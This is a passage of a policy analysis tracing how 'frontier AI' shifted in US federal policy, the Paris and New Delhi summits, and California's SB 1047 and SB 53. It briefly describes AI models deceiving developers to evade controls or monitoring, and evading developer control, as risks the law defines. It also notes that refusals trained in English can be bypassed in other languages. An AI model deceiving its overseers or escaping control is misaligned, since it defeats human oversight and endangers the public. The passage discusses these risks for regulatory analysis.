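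The press release did not repeal the rule. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make risk-based decisions about compliance, and reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 for a ruling on the announcement's legal status. Commerce sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) connects the withdrawn rule to the planned repeal of parts of the old one. The draft apparently went further than repeal, since Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that it would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Ten months after the announcement, the export threshold was still in the regulations, but nobody was enforcing it.

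### The renamed institute and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI kept almost exactly the role that NSM-25 had given the institute. It would be industry's main contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. But the list of risks changed. Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which were all in the memorandum, and asked CAISI to look for hidden weaknesses and malign influence in foreign systems. The memorandum's concerns about discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression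 were gone, and Lutnick did not name the risk of models acting autonomously, which the memorandum had included.

*Winning the Race*, the action plan that Trump had ordered in January, came out on 23 July 2025 and uses the term "frontier" throughout. One section covers keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. It warns that the most powerful systems might pose "novel national security risks" in the near future, through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier systems in partnership with the companies that develop them. It also makes a new argument, that because America leads in AI, dangers found in American models give a preview of what its adversaries will soon have.

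Elsewhere, the plan called for federal agencies to buy only from frontier language-model developers whose systems were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias", and for CAISI to study whether frontier models from China repeated the Communist Party's positions. An order on AI exports that Trump signed the same day, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (reproduced by George Mason University, 2025), referred to American leadership in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities". By the second half of 2025, federal officials were using "frontier" for models they wanted to test or buy, and for models they wanted America to be best at making. The plan did not specify how capable a model had to be to count as frontier.

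In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how CAISI staff had found security weaknesses in their systems. At the end of that month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them to be behind American models in performance and security.

### What ended and what continued

| | On 19 January 2025 | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "frontier" | In NSM-25 and official announcements | In the AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320 |
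| "Dual-use foundation model" as defined in Executive Order 14110 | In force | Revoked |
| "Frontier AI model" as defined in NSM-25 | In force | Still in force on paper |
| Duty to report models above 10^26 operations | In force, with a permanent rule proposed | Gone |
| Export licences for closed weights above 10^26 | Issued, compliance not yet due | On the books, not enforced |
| Voluntary testing | Under the AI Safety Institute | Under CAISI |

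When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the category's only binding duties on companies. Voluntary testing continued, and his officials still used the term "frontier AI" freely. The definition he revoked was for a different term, "dual-use foundation model". State laws later reused the order's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. There was no new federal designation until June 2026, when the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models".

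In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called the whole order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is hard to believe of the reporting section, which involved at most 15 companies and a few hundred hours of work for each. The complaint has more force against the order as a whole, which also dealt with civil rights, workers, consumers and the government's own use of AI, and told Commerce to keep updating the reporting thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the narrower objection that compute thresholds should not decide who must report. Compute is indeed a poor measure of danger, but an error in a reporting rule does fairly little harm if it only means some paperwork for the developer of a harmless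 model. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is worse, but abolishing the reporting duty did not fix that problem.

Critics of the change think the government gave companies too much freedom. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an early administration policy that left American firms relatively free and that began to tighten only in June 2026. In practice, the revocation left the government with less information about new models. Voluntary testing can reveal more than a written report because government experts can try the model themselves, but a company can decline it, and the August 2024 agreements covered only two developers. When xAI released Grok-3, it no longer had to tell the government how it had trained the model, how it was protecting the weights or how the model had performed in safety tests.

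## The summits in Paris and New Delhi

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. The summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, ended with a statement that contains neither the word "frontier" nor any new commitment on severe risks. India held the fourth summit in New Delhi a year later, and its declaration also leaves out "safety" and "risk". The term "frontier AI" returned there in the name of a new company pledge, but the pledge has very little to do with severe risks.

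### Counting "frontier" and "safety"

The simplest evidence of the change is how often the two words occur in the summit texts. The counts below use the UK government's version of the Bletchley Declaration, the Australian government's copies of the two Seoul texts, the Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the Paris Statement and, for New Delhi, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). They cover only the body text, not titles, headings or lists of signatories, and exclude related words such as "safe" and "safeguards". The lengths are approximate.

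| Text | Words | "Frontier" | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 8 | 12 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 680 | 2 | 8 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 1,770 | 13 | 20 |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 800 | 0 | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 |

"Safety" occurs 10 to 12 times per thousand words in the Bletchley declaration and both Seoul texts. In the Paris text the rate fell by half, and two of the four uses refer to earlier summits, one in the name of the Bletchley summit and the other in praise of the cooperation those summits had achieved. "Frontier" was already rare in the Seoul leaders' declaration, where one of its two uses is in the title of the companies' commitments. The ministers who met the next day wrote about severe risks in detail and used the word 13 times.

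A word count cannot show how much governments cared about a subject, or who removed a word and why. The Seoul leaders' annex on safety science, which is not in the table, uses "safety" 14 times and never uses "frontier", although it is about testing advanced AI throughout. One of the ministers' 20 uses of "safety" is in the phrase "social safety nets". The later texts also had to suit many more signatories, which tends to make wording blander. The zeros are therefore only a reason to look at what the later texts contain instead.

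### What replaced severe risk in Paris

The Paris signatories set out six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, ethical and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; steering its effects on jobs; making it environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance. They announced a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI projects, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and work.

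The only risks the signatories named were to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not mention weapons, loss of human control or the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose in time for the Paris summit. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not use their name, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

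France had several reasons for widening the agenda. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI optimistically and attract money to France's AI industry, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and he announced more than €109 billion of investment. The Paris summit also had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 participants from about 30. Most of those countries have no company that trains leading models, so a meeting about how a few American firms test theirs would have given them little to do.

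In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers wrote that they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and that respondents around the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI. They hoped to demystify the technology, "in a shift from science fiction to reality". In French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, described the wider agenda as an addition, saying that governments needed to do everything they could both to mitigate the risks and to help AI develop well.

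In practice, the Paris summit gave little attention to the risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a safety researcher who had come expecting it to continue Bletchley's work, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers relegated discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* to a back room. He added that participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He is hardly a neutral witness, but CSIS gives a similar account. The frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit, but none of the companies presented one there. They used the stage to show new products instead.

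It was reasonable for France to want a broader agenda, but that didn't require leaving out severe risk. The summit statement covered intellectual property and linguistic diversity, and it could also have included a sentence on biological weapons.

### Vance's speech and the missing signatures

On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he would speak about AI's opportunities and not about safety, the theme of the Bletchley meeting. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also criticized two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the data protection regulation, for burdening American firms. Critics and admirers remembered his line, quoted in The Spectator's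 *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance used the word "frontier" three times in the first seven minutes of his Paris speech. He listed "frontier algorithms" among America's strengths, asked Europeans to look to "this new frontier" with optimism, and described an industry at the frontier that needed electricity and chips. He used the word for a field in which America was ahead and intended to stay ahead, whereas governments at Bletchley had used it to mark where the worst risks lay.

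Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris Statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from Canada's list of signatories.

The American reasons are known mostly from press reports. CSIS wrote that the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, the American delegation objected specifically to any mention of existential risk, environmental impact or a role for the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk, so it met one of the three objections. It is hard to say whether the American objection caused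 that omission. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that the draft leaked on the first morning already made only a passing reference to Bletchley's aims, and the French may not have wanted to include existential risk anyway.

Britain gave almost the opposite explanation. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Downing Street denied following the Americans and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with.

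### Who was disappointed and who was pleased

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. In a statement published by Anthropic, he said the next one should focus on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, on security risks such as biological weapons and AI systems acting autonomously, and on the disruption of jobs. He welcomed the companies' safety plans but thought governments needed to enforce transparency about them and help measure the risks, including through outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had gone further and urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration, which it found vague and unambitious.

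People welcomed the change for different reasons. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. The Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, were glad to see governments turn from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work, but they wanted more regulation in those areas and regretted that the leading democracies could not agree on any. They also thought Vance had a point that calls for safety rules often come from large firms that stand to gain if the rules keep competitors out.

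Those who welcomed the change repeated the old complaint that talk of the frontier distracts from present harms. If the complaint was right, dropping the frontier should have made room for those harms, and to some extent it did. Energy use and jobs got far more attention than before. But the Paris Statement does not contain the words "fairness", "privacy" or "bias", all of which appear in the Bletchley Declaration. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of current harms notably muted. Attention turned mostly to investment instead. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Rob Reich, a political philosopher who took part in the summit week, described a shift towards opportunity and national self-interest.

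Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted separate talks on security among the countries that have leading AI companies and the experts to test their models, rather than a return to Bletchley's agenda at the next summit. He thought a summit that tried to cover extreme risks, economic growth and inclusion together would produce weak results on all of them. He also preferred separate talks partly because he expected the Trump administration to object less to rules that covered only the most advanced models. If he is right and the separate talks take place, what the summit texts leave out matters less than it seems.

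### Britain drops "safety" and keeps "frontier"

The British government had done more than any other to make frontier AI a policy category. After Bletchley, ministers told Parliament that the UK had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, to build the state's own capacity for safety testing and research. Days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, its fourth name in less than two years, counting its two as a taskforce.

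The new name fitted Britain's complaint that the Paris Statement neglected national security. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Severe risks had been the institute's main subject from the start, so the change was smaller than it may seem. Loss of control also remained a stated concern, at least for Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, whom Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes as calling it potentially catastrophic. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later.

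The term "frontier" stayed in use. In December 2025 the renamed institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, a public summary of what it had learned from two years of testing leading models. British officials had instead become uncomfortable with the word "safety", perhaps because it had come to suggest policing speech as well as preventing disasters.

Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, said in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Britain had popularised the term "frontier AI" but still had no legal definition of a frontier model, and no statute required companies to let the institute test one.

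### The declaration in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a shift from Bletchley's discussion of the existential risks of frontier systems to New Delhi's focus on AI's real-world effects, which was the focus the Indian hosts wanted. They prioritised innovation, development and inclusion over prescriptive regulation, according to *India’s AI Trajectory* (2026), a review of the event by the consultancy The Asia Group, and they presented India as a bridge between the rich AI economies and everyone else.

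The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. The theme closest to safety is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". Under it, the signatories recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that enable innovation. They also mention a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, and the signatories merely "take note" of most of the new projects.

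Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) reported that 89 countries and the EU endorsed this text. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China, the United States and Britain are on the list.

The United States and the United Kingdom signed the New Delhi Declaration after refusing to sign in Paris, which helps in assessing their reasons for the refusal. The American case is straightforward, because the New Delhi text left out nearly everything the Americans had reportedly objected to. It does not mention the United Nations, diversity or existential risk, it treats energy as a question of efficiency, and it promises respect for national sovereignty.

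Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. Both of its stated objections to the Paris Statement apply at least as strongly to the declaration, which has one vague clause about understanding "potential security aspects" and is no clearer on global governance. Tasioulas and his co-authors suspected in 2025 that Britain had refused to sign in Paris partly to align with the United States, and its endorsement of the declaration makes that more plausible. But Britain may also have decided that a second refusal over a non-binding text was not worth the trouble.

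### The Frontier AI Impact Commitments

On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names eleven companies behind them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The first seven had all signed the earlier pledge in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had "Safety" in its name where the New Delhi pledge has "Impact".

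Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* describes the pledge's two commitments in detail. Under the first, companies will improve the analysis of how people use AI in the economy, and will publish statistics from their own usage data by the next summit, which Switzerland is to host in Geneva in 2027. A company would take a large number of conversations with its chatbot, remove anything that identifies users, sort the conversations into categories such as programming or teaching, and publish the totals. Governments could use the figures to see which jobs AI is changing.

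Under the second, companies will evaluate how well their systems work in selected languages and cultural contexts, and work with local organisations on tests for languages that existing tests do not cover well. The table compares these terms with those of the Seoul pledge.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from a company's most capable models | Use of AI in the economy, and its quality across languages and cultures |
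| When companies assess | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Usage: after release. Languages: no stage set |
| Limit | Thresholds of intolerable risk | None |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Do not develop or deploy it | No equivalent |
| What companies publish | A safety framework, by February 2025 | Usage statistics, by the 2027 summit |
| What companies may hold back | Details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets | Anything that would break their privacy commitments to users |
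| Role of outsiders | Companies explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess models | Companies work with local organisations on language tests |

Another difference, not visible in the last two rows, is in what companies share with governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points to a Seoul clause under which companies that cannot publish information should still share it with trusted actors, including their home governments. In New Delhi, governments appear as possible partners who may hold useful data about local languages, and the reported terms give them no right to see anything that the public does not.

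The first commitment also produces data on typical use, which reveals little about severe risk. Under the Seoul pledge, companies assess what the worst user could do with a model, if possible before anyone has access to it. Usage statistics record what most people did with a model after its release. If one conversation in ten million helps someone towards a biological weapon, it will not be noticeable in the totals, and a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet will not appear in them.

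Still, the commitment meets a real need that Anthropic, a safety-minded company, had raised. Measuring AI's effects on work was the third of Amodei's requests after the Paris summit. Anthropic released an index of how people use its models the same week as that summit, so it had been publishing this kind of data for a year when it signed the commitment to do so.

Both pledges leave many decisions to the companies. The New Delhi signatories choose the languages, the tests and which of their systems to evaluate, so a company could test one model in three languages and claim to have complied. Signatories are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 began. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* called the multilingual commitment a massive step forward and the result of years of work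 by language researchers and civil society groups. Current models work much worse in some of the world's roughly 7,000 languages than in others, and companies had not previously jointly promised to measure the gap.

Multilingual testing can also be part of safety. In Seoul, ministers had included in the safety chapter of their statement the need for tests that consider cultural and linguistic diversity. In New Delhi, companies justified the same testing as a way to improve their products and widen access to them. Five months later, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, again treated it as a safety matter, citing the New Delhi pledge and applying it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks. Developers do little safety training in languages other than English,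 so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Tests for the most severe risks are especially likely to be in English, so they could miss this.

A company that followed the Forum's advice would both meet its New Delhi commitment and improve its safety testing. The commitment does not require better safety testing, however, because a company could also meet it by testing how well a model summarises a news article in Tamil.

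The New Delhi pledge did not cancel the Seoul commitments. After Paris, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that those commitments remained in place for their 20 signatories, but that their future was an open question now that the summits were focused on other topics. On paper, the seven companies that signed both pledges must still keep the first. But neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit set a new deadline for it, and voluntary pledges depend heavily on follow-up at later meetings.

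### Frontier AI as something to build

The New Delhi terms, as reported, no longer define "frontier" and instead apply it to the companies as a compliment. Vaishnaw spoke of leading frontier companies "along with India's own innovators", which separates the two groups, whereas The Asia Group described all eleven companies as leading frontier firms.

The Indian developers would probably not have qualified under the Seoul definition, which requires a model to match the most advanced ones. Sarvam AI presented its largest model, with 105 billion parameters, at the summit. By the usual formula for training compute, a model of that size would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than nine times as many as a model with a trillion parameters would need. It would need even more if only part of the network processed each token, as in many recent models. The model's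 selling point was its support for 22 Indian languages, which would not count under a definition of the frontier based on danger or compute.

Governments had good reason to want such companies in the group. At Bletchley, being a frontier developer meant having a special responsibility for safety. By the time of the Paris and New Delhi summits, leaders were competing to have the most advanced AI at home. In Paris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that leadership in AI could still be won and announced a programme intended to bring total European investment to €200 billion, including very large computing centres that the Commission calls AI gigafactories. In New Delhi, Indian officials confirmed investment commitments of more than $250 billion and planned to buy 20,000 more advanced chips. A government can try to reach the frontier while regulating it, as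 the EU was doing, but the ambition makes it less eager to describe the frontier mainly as a source of danger.

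## California's path from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mostly requires disclosure. It was the first American law to define "frontier model" and impose duties on companies based on that definition.

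### SB 1047 and its "covered models"

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, put "frontier" in the title of his bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and in the name of a new Board of Frontier Models. But the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) don't use the word, and the bill's duties applied to "covered models". A model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

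The 10^26 computing threshold matched the one in Biden's order, which was still in force, but the $100 million price test was new. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) presented the price test as a reassurance to start-ups, because only the legislature could change the dollar amount, while state officials would update the computing threshold from 2027.

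The price test would have weakened the bill over time. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, so it costs more than $100 million only if an hour on one chip costs more than about $1.80. If prices fell below that, the bill would not cover a new model trained with just over 10^26 operations, even though it would be no less capable than an earlier model that was covered. The bill also raised the dollar limit each year with inflation.

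The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and acts by a model with little human oversight that would be serious crimes if a person committed them, when either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model. They had to protect it from theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill prohibited both release and such use if an unreasonable risk remained. It also required yearly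 independent audits of compliance from 2026 and reports of safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

SB 1047's ban on release resembled what companies had promised in Seoul, but it would have let the Attorney General challenge in court a company's decision about what risk was intolerable. The Seoul commitments left that decision to each company. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

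### Newsom's veto

The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also made an unusual intervention, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

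In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

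Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous, but he used this to justify vetoing the bill when it is a reason to cover more models. His point about high-risk settings suits a law about hiring or medical software better than one about weapons, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, which people wouldn't normally consider a high-risk setting.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener similarly complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and regretted that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while the bill could still be changed. He added that the veto left developers facing no binding restrictions from American policymakers. This was slightly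 exaggerated, because Biden's reporting duty was still in force, but it became almost true four months later. One of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety.

### The California Report

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three academics to work out a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. They led a group of about 20 scholars and published a draft in March 2025. After receiving more than 60 comments, they finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. They took no position on any particular bill.

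Since Newsom had objected to the threshold, the group's advice on thresholds is the part that bears most directly on the veto. They sorted the possible measures into four kinds:

- **The developer**, for example its number of employees.
- **The cost of making the model**, including training compute.
- **The model itself**, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
- **The model's impact**, for example how many businesses use it.

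The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compared possible regulatory thresholds by how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can know training compute early, but they get test results only after training and user numbers only after release, which is too late for a rule about how to train a model safely.

The group still advised against using compute alone. They thought it might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. They were most sceptical of general measures of company size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build an influential model, and a size limit might also catch a very large firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. They found test results and impact promising but not yet practical, and they wanted a way to replace the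 chosen measure altogether if it stopped working.

Otherwise, the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would publish how they handle risk and outsiders would have the means to check. To make this possible, it proposed legal protection for independent researchers who test models, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It suggested that reporting be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and that the system start with a narrowly defined set of harms and expand as officials learned more.

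### SB 53's definitions

Wiener announced a month later that he would expand SB 53, a bill he had introduced in January, in line with these recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the new version as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains definitions that build on one another.

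SB 53 defines a **foundation model** in roughly the usual way but adds that the developer must have designed it for general output. This excludes the large protein models that developers had to report under Biden's order.

SB 53 defines a **frontier model** as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material modification. This prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by moving work from the original run into later stages. SB 1047's definition had no rule for adding the stages together. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's price test, so cheaper computing no longer takes a model outside the definition.

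SB 53 therefore defines "frontier" by a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations, whereas the California Report had used the word for the most capable models of the day. The report's examples from March 2025 included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A developer that intends to use more than 10^26 operations counts as one as soon as training starts.

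A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business. The California Report had warned against this sort of general company-size measure, though SB 53 uses it only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

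- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a criminal who closely directs a model through a billion-dollar hack falls outside the cyberattack clause because a human is supervising the model. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. Two separate incidents that each cause $600 million in damage don't meet SB 53's damage threshold either, because their losses aren't combined. The definition also excludes information already public in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and losses in share value.

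SB 53 defines a **critical safety incident** as one of four events. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to bring out such behaviour. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt.

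### Counting the compute

Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

7 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

The total is a tenth below the line, so the company can release the model without any duty under SB 53, provided it has no plans to take it further and no other frontier model. A few months later it fine-tunes the model with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations:

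9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

The model's total training compute passes 10^26 operations two thirds of the way through this last stage, which makes the updated version a frontier model even though no single stage comes near that amount. If the company had planned all three stages from the beginning, it would have been a frontier developer from the first day of training.

Under SB 53, a company that has trained a frontier model and had $300 million in revenue last year is a frontier developer. With $2 billion, it would be a large frontier developer, even if most of that revenue came from unrelated business. If the smaller company's revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, the additional duties of a large frontier developer will apply to it starting in 2028.

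The law is less clear about how to count operations when two companies share the training. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that another firm trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds the final 1.5 × 10^25 itself. The law could be read to count both companies' operations, which would make the result a frontier model, or to count only the start-up's own. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had asked the legislature to clarify whether an original developer is responsible for models that others have substantially modified, but the final text doesn't settle that either.

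### Duties and penalties

The table sets out what the law requires of the two companies in the example.

| | Frontier developer ($300 million) | Large frontier developer ($2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, by its release | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
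| Risks from using models internally | No duty | Confidential summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk | None about catastrophic risk or about following its framework |
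| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; tell covered staff their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

Incident reports and the internal summaries go to the California Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour reports go to the appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police. The public can also report incidents, but the office may choose not to review those reports.

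The safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must cover ten topics. These include the company's thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased weights and its plans for handling incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, which the Seoul pledge left out. But the company only has to describe its approach to each topic. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Companies also decide how much to use outside evaluators, as they did under the Seoul pledge.

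SB 53's main advance on the Seoul commitments is that large developers must do what their frameworks promise. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, but they must also publish and justify material changes to the frameworks, so the public can at least see when a promise is weakened.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. One violation would cost the larger company in the example at most 0.05% of its annual revenue. The smaller company must report critical safety incidents, but the section on penalties does not mention frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, so it is unclear what would happen if it failed to report one. Whistleblowers can sue either company themselves.

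### Models behind the frontier

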